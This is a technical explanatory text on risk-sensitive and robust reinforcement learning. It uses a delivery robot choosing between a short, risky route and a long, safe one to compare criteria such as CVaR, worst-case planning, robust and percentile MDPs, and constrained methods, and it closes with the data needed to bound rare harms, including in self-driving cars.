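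The criterion is also hard to use when learning without a model. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier saw no obvious way to turn it into a model-free learning algorithm, although Borkar had recently derived one for finite problems.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(R) du.

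The value at risk, VaR_u, is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction u. At p = 0.01, the worst 5% of short trips consists of the 1% with a fall and another 4% without one. The 5% CVaR is the average return of these trips, (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −12, compared with 6 for the long route. For any p ≤ α, the CVaR of the short route is 10 − 110p/α, so at α = 0.05 the robot takes the short route only if p is below about 0.0018.

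Using value at risk alone would be less safe. At p = 0.049, slightly less than 5% of trips involve a fall, so the short route's 5% value at risk is 10. That value doesn't reflect the falls at all, even though they lower the expected return to 4.6.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of a policy equals its expected result under the worst changes to the transition probabilities within a certain budget. An imaginary adversary may multiply the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δ_t, provided that the probabilities still add up to one and that, along every possible run,

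δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α.

With α = 5%, the budget is 20. The adversary can raise the robot's chance of a fall from 0.01 to 0.2, and the ordinary expected return at p = 0.2 is −12, the same as the CVaR. In a longer run, the adversary could use the full factor of 20 on one step or a factor of about 4.5 on each of two steps. Because one budget covers the whole run, CVaR is less conservative than robust planning that allows the worst case at every step.

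The choice under CVaR also depends on the period over which the return is totaled. If the robot takes the short route on all of 100 trips at p = 0.01, the 5% CVaR of the total return is about 621, compared with 600 for the long route. CVaR therefore selects the long route for a single trip but the short route for the series, because in most of the worst 5% of series only three or four trips end in a fall. Under the variance and exponential criteria, the choice is the same for one trip and for 100, because their values add up over independent trips.

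Chow and colleagues tested CVaR on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, and a collision cost 40 and ended the run. After planning on an accurate map, they shifted about half of the obstacles by one square and ran each policy 400 times. The policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times, and the one that minimised CVaR at α = 0.11 failed five times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy cost about 4% more (18.88 against 18.14). The theorem does not fully explain this result, because it covers only errors that multiply a probability by some factor, and a shifted obstacle can make a collision possible where its probability was zero. Staying farther from obstacles probably helped with both kinds of error.

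The equivalence holds for a fixed policy, but the planning algorithm that Chow and colleagues built on it can return a suboptimal policy. The algorithm tracks the remaining risk level as part of the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the returned policy is suboptimal however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has divided its budget, whereas in the actual problem the agent commits to a policy before the adversary picks the worst changes. Methods that track the accumulated reward instead avoid this error but require more computation.

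Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value calculated in this way is an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every initial risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

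### The worst possible outcome

The most cautious criterion considers only the worst run that could occur:

maximise min R(w), over all runs w that are possible under the policy.

The short route is then worth −100 whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a billion.

An example by Heger, which García and Fernández reproduce, shows the benefit of planning for the worst outcome. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. For the other policy, both are 310 + 2γ. The worst-case criterion selects the second policy, which lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst case by 266. Few designers would object to that exchange, but the criterion would select the same policy if it lowered the expected return by 100 instead of 1.

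Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, also introduced a learning algorithm for this criterion, Q̂-learning. It stores an estimate Q̂ for each state and action, and after each step updates it by the rule

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The estimate can go down but never up. If the delivery robot starts with high estimates, it takes the short route until its first fall, which happens after 100 trips on average at p = 0.01, and never takes it again. The robot ends up with the most cautious policy, but it has to fall once to get there.

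In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a "cliff world" with random movements. According to García and Fernández, the algorithm was so pessimistic that this could do more harm than good, and the agent did not reach the goal. A likely reason is that falling off the cliff was a possible outcome of almost every action, so the agent had no basis for preferring one to another. Gaskett's alternative replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with a weighted average of the best and worst next actions:

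(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′).

This β is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β in exponential utility. At β = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning but sometimes reached the goal.

### Dangers that do not affect the return

Geibel and Wysotzki point out that a criterion based only on the return can leave out the danger entirely. In their grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing if it ends in an error state. Any move can go in the wrong direction, so every policy can end in an error state and all policies have the same worst outcome. The 5% CVaR is also the same, zero, for every policy that fails at least 5% of the time.

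Variance can also be misleading. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goals. Without discounting, a policy that succeeds with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both a 90% and a 10% success rate. Subtracting variance from the expected return would still favour the better policy here, but only because its expected return is higher.

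In their second example, a controller regulates the outflow of a tank while random inflows raise and lower the level. The return is highest when the outflow stays at exactly 0.8, so always choosing 0.8 gives the best possible return in every run, with no variance. With the inflows they used, however, this policy raises the average level to 0.74, just under the upper limit of 0.75, and the level exceeds the limit in roughly 30% of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-sensitive algorithm on this task, with settings from risk-seeking to risk-averse, and found it insensitive to the setting. If the return does not include the damage, making the agent more averse to bad returns does not help, but adding a separate cost, as in a constrained MDP, does.

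### When the robot does not know p

All four criteria change how inherent risk is weighted, and the robot needs p to calculate any of them. If it has made a few short trips without a fall and estimates p at zero, every criterion gives the short route a value of 10. CVaR partly protects against an estimate that is too low but not zero, since a level of 5% allows for an estimate twenty times too low. With an estimate of 0.001, the 5% CVaR is 7.8 and the robot takes the short route. If p is really 0.04, the estimate is forty times too low, and the short route's expected return is 5.6.

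A Bayesian robot instead assigns a probability to each possible value of p and updates these probabilities after every trip. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that p = 0.01 and a 10% probability that p = 0.2. The results for three plans over 100 trips are as follows.

| Plan | Expected total return | 5% CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 600 | 600 |
| Always the short route | 681 | −1,550 |
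| Short route until the first fall, then long | 756 | 496 |

The third plan is better by both measures than always taking the short route, because a fall is evidence that p is high. But always taking the long route is still the best of the three plans by CVaR, and a robot that does this never learns what p is.

For the second plan, the CVaR depends heavily on how the calculation handles uncertainty about p. If the robot used only its average estimate, p = 0.029, it would get a 5% CVaR of about +250. This is far too optimistic, because if p is 0.2, the robot will fall repeatedly. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR to the expected return under each possible model, which accounts only for parameter uncertainty. For the robot, this gives −1,200, the average total if p is 0.2. The figure of −1,550 also includes bad luck when p is 0.2.

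In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) optimised a risk measure over both kinds of uncertainty in this Bayesian setting and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. They extended the equivalence result so that the adversary divides its budget of 1/α between making bad models more likely and making bad transitions more likely within each model. Their algorithm searches through possible sequences of events while playing against this adversary.

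One of their tests was a betting game in which the agent started with 10 units of money and could bet in six rounds. It didn't know its chance of winning, which averaged about 91% under its initial belief. In the other test, a car had to choose between types of road with unknown travel times. They ran each method 2,000 times and drew a new true model from the initial belief for every run.

| What the planner optimises | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: mean | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: mean |
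|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.00 | 59.36 | 5.56 | 50.16 |
| 3% CVaR, using the average model | 0.00 | 15.72 | 20.65 | 30.13 |
| 3% CVaR, using the whole belief | 9.98 | 10.00 | 23.51 | 29.56 |

In the betting game, planning with the average model gave up most of the gains and still lost everything in the worst 3% of runs. Rigter and colleagues explain that the average model underestimates the chance of losing repeatedly, which is the same mistake as using p = 0.029 for the robot. The planner that used the whole belief avoided these losses by hardly betting at all, but gave up 83% of the mean return. In the driving test, it gave up 41%. This planner gave up less when it was less cautious. When it optimised the worst 20% of runs in the betting game, its mean return was 46.84, and its average over those runs was 20.09, compared with a worst-20% average of 17.07 for the planner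 that maximised expected return.

The method does not scale well, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. Planning took about four minutes per driving episode. A competing policy-gradient method did slightly better on the worst 3% in that test (23.92), after more than ten hours of training. Hau and colleagues also list this work as relying on the flawed CVaR decomposition. The flaw invalidates the claim that solving the game gives the optimal policy, but it does not affect the measured returns.

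In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), the agent keeps a belief about the transition probabilities and calculates the approximate mean and variance of its belief about the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps. It then uses them to calculate an approximate upper bound on the risk with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to exceed its mean by a given amount. Unlike the variance of the return, this variance measures parameter uncertainty, so it shrinks as the agent collects data.

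If the delivery robot started with all values of p equally likely and then made 100 short trips without a fall, its mean estimate of p would be 0.0098. Cantelli's inequality would show only that p is below about 0.052 with 95% probability. This bound is above the break-even value of 0.036, so by this method the robot would still not have enough evidence to choose the short route with 95% confidence.

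## Planning for the worst model that fits the evidence

The delivery robot can also plan without a belief about how likely each value of p is. It needs only a range of values that the evidence has not ruled out, and it picks the route with the best expected return at the worst value in that range. A robust MDP applies this rule to a whole environment. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition models replaces the single known model. The planner solves

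max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_{π,P}[R],

where E_{π,P}[R] is the expected return of policy π if P is the true model.

García and Fernández list this as a worst-case criterion, next to Heger's, but it evaluates a policy by its average return under the worst model instead of by its worst run. If p lies between 0 and 0.03, the robust robot takes the short route because the average return is 6.7 even at p = 0.03, whereas Heger's criterion would reject that route.

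The robust criterion therefore guards against parameter uncertainty but is risk-neutral about inherent uncertainty. To guard against both, a designer can combine it with the methods of the previous two sections. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines robust and constrained MDPs as separate extensions of the ordinary MDP, so a problem can combine the two.

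### The robust Bellman update

Ordinary planning uses the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proved that a small change adapts this update to uncertainty sets. Iyengar developed a similar theory of robust dynamic programming at about the same time. For rewards, the robust update is

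v(s) ← max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s,a) contains the plausible probabilities of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The planner carries it out for every state as follows:

1. It takes the current estimates v(s′) for all possible next states.
2. For each action, it finds the probabilities in 𝒫(s,a) that give the lowest average of these estimates.
3. It multiplies that lowest average by γ and adds the reward for the action.
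4. It stores the highest result among the actions as the new v(s).

The planner repeats this until the values stop changing. They converge because each round shrinks the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size.

Suppose an action can lead to five states with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with an estimated probability of 0.2. The average value is 3. A common type of set contains all distributions within a given L1 distance of the estimate. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so a distance of 0.2 lets the planner move 0.1 of probability from one state to another. The worst change moves it from the state worth 5 to the state worth 1, which makes the average in step 2 equal to 2.6.

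Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred sets based on likelihood, which contain every model that fits the observed data nearly as well as the best one. They warned that separate intervals for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. With likelihood sets, step 2 reduces to minimising a convex function of one variable, which a computer can do by repeatedly halving an interval. Robust planning then takes longer than ordinary planning by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

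*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time for a fixed γ when the uncertainty sets are defined by linear inequalities. The algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each iteration solves one linear program for the whole MDP and a smaller one for each state and action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives strongly polynomial bounds for sets based on L1 distance or on the largest change in any single probability. In these bounds, the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

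### The guarantee and the size of the set

If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the policy's true expected return is at least the computed worst-case value, because that value is the lowest across all models in the set. If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) apply this argument to a policy planned for the worst model in a statistical confidence region. The policy achieves at least its worst-case performance at the region's confidence level.

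For the robot, whose true p is 0.01, different sets give the following results.

| Set for p | Short route's worst value | Route chosen | Guaranteed return per trip | True return per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 8.9 | short | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0 to 0.03 | 6.7 | short | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 4.5 | long | 6 | 6 |
| 0 to 1 | −100 | long | 6 | 6 |

All four guarantees are true, because every set contains 0.01. But with a set from 0 to 0.05 the robot stays on the long route and loses 2.9 per trip, exactly as much as if it knew nothing about p. The loss does not grow gradually with the set. It appears when the upper end passes the break-even point of 0.036. Below that point, a smaller set raises the guaranteed return but does not change what the robot does or earns. (A set that stopped at 0.005 would promise 9.45, which is false.)

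The robot also cannot shrink the set while it stays on the long route. A robust planner does not explore on its own, because its objective does not reward actions for the information they would provide. This matters less in a task with fixed data. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, consider such tasks, for instance in medicine or agriculture, where experiments are expensive or slow. They call a lower bound on the return a safe return estimate if it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the estimate is low, the operator has reason not to deploy the policy yet and can collect more data or keep the existing policy.

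### Why planners let every state be at its worst

Step 2 of the update picks the worst probabilities for each state-action pair separately. This is correct only if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that any plausible probabilities for one pair can occur together with any plausible probabilities for the rest. In an s-rectangular set, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on one another, but those for different states are still independent.

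Wiesemann and colleagues proved that without some such structure, even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard in general. The best policy may also have to randomise and depend on the whole history of the run.

A rectangular set can include dangers that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose the short route has two corners, and the robot knows that exactly one of them is oily but not which one. The oily corner causes a fall with a probability of up to 0.03, and the dry one is safe, so the short route is worth at least 6.7. A rectangular set has to allow a probability of up to 0.03 at each corner independently, so it includes a model with oil at both, even though the robot knows this is impossible. In that model the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.97², or about 0.059, and the short route is worth only 3.5, so the robot takes the long route.

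The same exaggeration arises when the set comes from data. If the robot estimates the probabilities at ten corners from separate samples, each estimate may be too low. The rectangular planner plans for the case where all ten are too low by the maximum amount, which is very unlikely.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposed an alternative in which the environment can deviate from its estimated probabilities only a limited number of times. In the oil example, with a limit of one deviation per trip, the robot would calculate the correct worst value of 6.7. The planner can handle the limit by including the number of remaining deviations in the state. CVaR planning is similar in that the adversary has one budget for the whole run.

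Goyal and Grand-Clément (2022), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, instead model the transition probabilities as linear functions of shared, uncertain factors. This suits problems where a common cause affects many states. In a medical model, for example, the same unknown property of a disease may influence how patients get worse at every stage.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only s-rectangular models, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, are tractable without any assumption about the rewards. They also identified many "weakly tractable" models, which need such an assumption. A designer who wants a less pessimistic set therefore has to accept restrictions on the problem or a harder calculation.

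Rectangular planning also lets the worst-case probabilities change at every step, although the true ones are usually fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that this makes no difference to the optimal worst-case value in discounted problems without a time limit. With a time limit of N steps, the difference shrinks in proportion to γ^N, which is below 1% when γ = 0.99 and N = 500.

### Percentile criteria

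A robust planner gives full weight to the worst model in its set, however unlikely that model is. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a criterion between this pessimistic view and an optimistic one. The planner starts with a Bayesian belief about the true model and solves

maximise y subject to P( E_{π,P}[R] ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε.

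The expectation averages over inherent uncertainty, and the outer probability is over the unknown model P. With ε = 0.05, the criterion ranks policies by the expected return they reach or exceed with 95% probability.

Consider again the robot that started with all values of p equally likely and then made 100 short trips without a fall. It now believes with 95% probability that p is below 0.029, so the short route's expected return is at least 6.8 with 95% probability, and the robot takes that route. With the looser bound of 0.052 that Cantelli's inequality gave for the same belief, it would stay on the long route and lose 2.9 in expected return per trip solely because the calculation is less exact.

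Like value at risk, the percentile criterion has the weakness of ignoring how bad things are beyond the chosen percentile. If the robot assigns 90% probability to p = 0.01 and 10% to p = 0.2, the short route scores 8.9 at ε = 0.1 and −12 at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the score would still be 8.9 even if the robot fell on every trip under the worse model.

The criterion is also difficult to optimise. Delage and Mannor showed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010) that the general problem is NP-hard. One workaround is to build a set that contains the true model with probability 1 − ε and solve the robust MDP. Its value is a lower bound on the percentile, but the bound can be loose. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion using Robust MDPs* (2021) shows that the loss depends on the span of the set along the value function, which is how much the average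 value of the next state varies between the models in the set. If two next states have the same value, uncertainty about which of them will follow does not add to the loss.

### Smaller sets from Bayesian beliefs

Most planners build their sets from concentration inequalities, which hold for any true distribution. Petrik and Russell give the usual L1 version. For S states, A actions and n observations of a state-action pair, the set contains all distributions p with

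‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) · log(S · A · 2^S / δ) ),

where p̄ contains the observed frequencies. The term 2^S makes the set grow with the number of states. With 100 states, two actions, δ = 5% and 100 observations of each pair, the permitted distance is 1.25. The planner must then assume that up to 62% of the probability could move to the worst state. Few policies look acceptable under that assumption.

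If the ranking of the states by value is known in advance, a much smaller set is enough. The term 2^S becomes S, the distance falls to 0.51, and at most 25% of the probability can move. The ranking is rarely known in advance, though it is in some inventory and medical problems.

The first Bayesian method of Petrik and Russell starts with a belief about the probabilities and draws samples from it. For each state and action, it builds the smallest L1 region around the average that contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ/(SA). Dividing δ among the SA state-action pairs ensures the whole set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. If prior knowledge is informative, this region can be far smaller than one from a concentration inequality.

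Their second method, RSVF, makes use of the fact that the robust update needs only one number from each distribution: the average value of the next state. A lower bound on this average is sufficient, even if the set omits the true distribution. The difficulty is that the values depend on the set, while the right set depends on the values. RSVF deals with this by repetition:

1. It starts with a guess at the value function.
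2. It builds a small set that gives a safe lower bound for every value function found so far.
3. It solves the robust MDP with this set, which produces a new value function.
4. It checks whether the set is also safe for the new value function. If not, it adds the function to the list and goes back to step 2.

RSVF may never finish, but it can fall back on the larger Bayesian regions for any pairs that still fail the check. When it does finish, its guarantee covers only the policy it returns, which is enough for an operator who will run that policy. An ordinary confidence region gives a valid lower bound for every policy at once.

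*Beyond Confidence Regions* tested how tight these bounds are in several experiments. The simplest used a single update with five possible next states worth 1 to 5, repeated on 200 simulated data sets, with a required confidence of 95%. Both the concentration-inequality sets and the Bayesian regions gave a safe bound every time. RSVF's bound was closer to the true value but was too high in 5% of cases, the maximum allowed. An estimate from the average model was closer still but had no useful safety guarantee. The true probabilities came from the same distribution that the Bayesian methods used as their prior, so the test did not cover the case where the prior is wrong.

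The methods were more cautious than necessary in full MDPs. Petrik and Russell ran 100 repetitions of RiverSwim, a small standard task in which an agent swims against a current. They also tested a model of a growing species with 20 population levels, where a manager decides at each step whether to apply a treatment. RSVF gave the tightest safe bounds in both tests, but none of the robust methods had any violations. Petrik and Russell conclude that even RSVF is too conservative and suggest that non-rectangular sets would help. They measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the best possible true return, so the results are better evidence of how tight the guarantees were than of how well the policies performed.

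Other methods use more of the belief than a single set can express. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Xu and Mannor describe the uncertainty with several nested sets, each with its own confidence level, and reduce the problem to a standard robust MDP. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the designer choose a risk measure at each of two levels. Its algorithm alternates between updating the belief and planning, so the policy can become more or less cautious as data arrive.

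### The trade-off between likely and worst-case performance

A designer usually has a best estimate of the model as well as a set. The robust criterion ignores the best estimate once the set is fixed. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor object that this can produce mediocre performance under every plausible model, and that the result depends heavily on a set which designers often choose by rule of thumb. They maximise a weighted sum instead:

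λ · (return under the estimated model) + (1 − λ) · (return under the worst model).

Suppose the robot's best estimate of p is 0.01 and its set runs from 0 to 0.05. The short route returns 8.9 under the estimate and 4.5 in the worst case, and the long route returns 6 in both. A purely robust robot takes the long route, which returns 2.9 less per trip under the estimate but avoids a possible loss of 1.5. With the weighted sum, the robot takes the short route if λ is above 0.34.

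Designers rarely know the right λ in advance, so Xu and Mannor calculate the best policies for all values of λ together. When only the rewards are uncertain and each state's uncertainty is independent of the others', this is a parametric linear program, which an algorithm similar to the simplex method can solve. The designer can then see all the possible compromises before choosing one.

They tested the method on a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator could replace the machine at a known cost or keep it running at a cost that rose with wear and was known only to within an interval. The policy that was best under the estimated costs had an expected total cost of 16.79 and a worst-case total of 29.28. For the fully robust policy, these figures were 18.76 and 25.68. Complete protection against errors in the running costs therefore raised the expected cost and lowered the worst-case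 cost, each by about 12%.

Xu and Mannor then simulated each policy with 300 random draws of the running costs. Policies close to the estimated optimum had the best ordinary average, but they did worse than more robust policies when the score gave more weight to large costs. The estimated costs in this simulation equaled the true averages, so robustness also helped a risk-averse operator whose estimates were correct.

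The method does not extend easily to uncertain transition probabilities. Xu and Mannor give an example in which an agent can reach state X by two paths, each with a 50% chance. In X, it can take a guaranteed reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 8 under the estimated model and 4 under the worst one. The two models have equal weight.

On one path, the agent always reaches X. The gamble scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the certain reward scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the gamble is better. On the other path, the estimated model leads to a different state with a reward of 10, and the agent reaches X only in the worst model. The gamble gives 4 in that model and the certain reward gives 5, so the certain reward is better. The agent has to remember how it reached X, so a planner that considers only the present state cannot find the best policy. In larger problems, the number of possible histories may make the calculation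 impractical.

### Limits on expected cost under every plausible model

A robust constrained MDP requires the expected cost to stay within budget under every model in the set, as the method of Wendl and colleagues does during learning. Suppose the robot may have at most two expected falls in 100 trips and knows only that p is at most 0.03. It can make 66 short trips, because 66 × 0.03 = 1.98. If the true p is 0.01, its expected total return is 791. If it knew p, it could take the short route every time within the same budget and earn an expected 890. Under a stricter requirement of a 95% chance of no falls, it could make only one short trip, compared with five if it knew p.

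Larger problems need an algorithm, but the standard one, the Lagrangian method, loses its usual justification in the robust setting. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that the method relies on strong duality, which means that subtracting the cost from the reward with the right weight gives the same optimal return as imposing the cost limit. In an ordinary constrained MDP, strong duality holds if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. In the robust version, each policy has its own worst model, and strong duality can fail even when such a policy exists.

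The worst model for the return may also differ from the worst model for the cost. For example, a floor with a lot of grip might slow the robot down, while a slippery one makes it fall. A planner that adds return and cost and finds one worst model for the sum is solving a different problem from one that finds the worst model for each separately.

Ganguly and colleagues avoid the price altogether. They write the objective as a cost J₀ to minimise, with further costs J₁, J₂ and so on that have budgets b₁, b₂ and so on. All of these are worst-case values, each calculated under its own worst model. Their algorithm, RNPG, solves

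min_π max{ J₀(π)/λ, max_n [ J_n(π) − b_n ] }.

If λ is large, the first term is small, so any substantial violation exceeds it, and the algorithm changes the policy to reduce that violation. Once all costs are within their budgets, the first term is larger and the algorithm improves the objective. CRPO similarly switches between reducing violations and improving the objective.

RNPG provably finds a policy that stays within every budget and whose objective is at most ε worse than the optimum, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². This requires the optimal policy to stay below each budget by a known margin. Without a known margin, the policy may exceed a budget by up to ε, and the number of iterations is proportional to 1/ε⁴. The best earlier method, EPIRC-PGS (Kitamura and colleagues, 2024), also permits a violation of ε and needs slightly more than 1/ε⁴ iterations. It searches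 for the best achievable objective by repeated halving, solving a complete problem at each stage.

The proof makes a very restrictive assumption about the uncertainty set. For some β below 1, every plausible probability p must satisfy γp ≤ βp₀, where p₀ is the probability in the simulator. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as requiring that anything possible in reality also be possible in the simulator. But the inequality also requires every true probability to be less than 1/γ times the simulated one. With γ = 0.99, if the simulated probability of a fall is 0.01, the true probability can be at most about 0.0101. That leaves almost no room for the errors that robust planning is meant to cover. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the condition in their experiments and report that the algorithm still worked well.

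The experiments used small environments. In a version of RiverSwim with six states, where the safety cost rose towards the far bank, RNPG found a policy within the limit and EPIRC-PGS did not. In a randomly generated MDP with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG met its constraint and earned more reward than EPIRC-PGS. The experiments measured running time in seconds in four environments, and RNPG was faster in all of them.

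| Environment | RNPG | EPIRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EPIRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim with a safety cost | 49 | 191 | 290 |
| Random MDP | 78 | 290 | 453 |
| Modified Frozen Lake | 160 | 454 | 620 |
| Garbage collector | 177 | 345 | 490 |

RNPG used λ = 50 throughout, which avoids tuning but is too small for the theorem to give a strong guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the paper's formula permits a violation of up to 4, when the total discounted cost can be at most 100. The tests therefore showed better safety than the proof guarantees. Ganguly and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, which was the only method to stay within the limit when balancing a pole on a cart, but they have no bound on the number of iterations for that version.

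All of these limits apply to the expected total cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly et al., 2026) instead limits the highest cost at any point in a run, because one large violation can be catastrophic. It shows that strong duality can fail for this type of limit even when the agent knows the model exactly, which weakens the case for the Lagrangian methods used earlier. For the robust version, it solves an easier surrogate problem. With suitable settings, the surrogate's solution has the same worst-case return as the original problem's solution and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

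## How much data brings the uncertainty low enough

A robust planner's guarantee is useful only if the uncertainty set is small enough that, even under the worst model in the set, some policy beats what the agent could already do safely. How small that is depends on the decision. The delivery robot can always earn 6 on the long route, so the 95% upper bound on its fall probability p has to be below the break-even value of 4/110, or about 0.036.

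Some methods' guarantees are accurate only when uncertainty is low. Moldovan and Abbeel raise this objection to Delage and Mannor's method for Gaussian uncertainty.

### Counting trips without a fall

The chance of making n short trips in a row without a fall is (1 − p)^n. After such a record, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any larger p would make the record even less likely. The bound reaches the break-even value when

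n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 4/110) ≈ 80.9,

so the robot needs 81 trips. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This gives the rule of three: n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Many proofs use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which applies to the average of any independent numbers between 0 and 1. With an observed frequency p̂ and a failure probability δ, it gives

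p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With p̂ = 0 and δ = 0.05, this bound drops below 0.036 only after 1,133 trips. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every fall probability, including 0.5, where outcomes vary much more than when falls are rare, so its margin shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. At p = 0.01, the robot has about one chance in 90,000 of making 1,133 trips without a fall.

Even the shorter test is dangerous. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one fall within 81 trips is 56%, so the robot will probably suffer the harm that the evidence is meant to rule out. A better statistical method would not avoid this. A record without falls is evidence against p = 0.036 only because we would expect about three falls in 81 trips at that rate.

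A single fall does not prove the route is bad, so the designer can plan a longer test that allows a few falls. Passing any of the following tests shows with 95% confidence that p is below the break-even value.

| Falls allowed | Trips in the test | Chance of passing if p = 0.01 | Expected falls if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 129 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 171 | 75% | 1.7 |

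The designer has to choose one of these tests in advance. If the robot plans 81 trips but extends the test to 129 after a fall, the route gets two chances to pass. A route exactly at the break-even value would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. An agent that recalculates its bound after every trip needs a wider bound that holds for all trip counts simultaneously.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lengthens the fall-free test only from 81 trips to 187, because the number of trips depends on δ through a logarithm. A value of p close to the threshold requires far more trips. At p = 0.03 the short route is still better, by 0.7 per trip, but the robot would typically need about 2,300 trips and 70 falls to show it.

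Strict promises also take a lot of data to support. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of no fall in 100 trips can allow five short ones if p is at most about 0.0102. Showing that p is this low takes 293 short trips without a fall, far more than the five it would allow, and at p = 0.01 the robot has only a 5% chance of completing them all without falling.

### Harms too rare to count

By the rule of three, the rarer a catastrophe is, the more trials are needed to bound its probability. An agent needs about three million trials without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that one happens less than once in a million trials.

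Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. A perfect record over 3.9 million miles is enough for reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles is enough for reported crashes.

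Actual driving has since reached this scale. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers on similar streets, or about three crashes compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Given three crashes, the exact 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, or 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21.

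The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Fatal crashes are a subset of these crashes, so the same upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles applies to them. This is above Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09, although the bound counts vehicles in crashes and their figure counts people killed, a slightly different measure.

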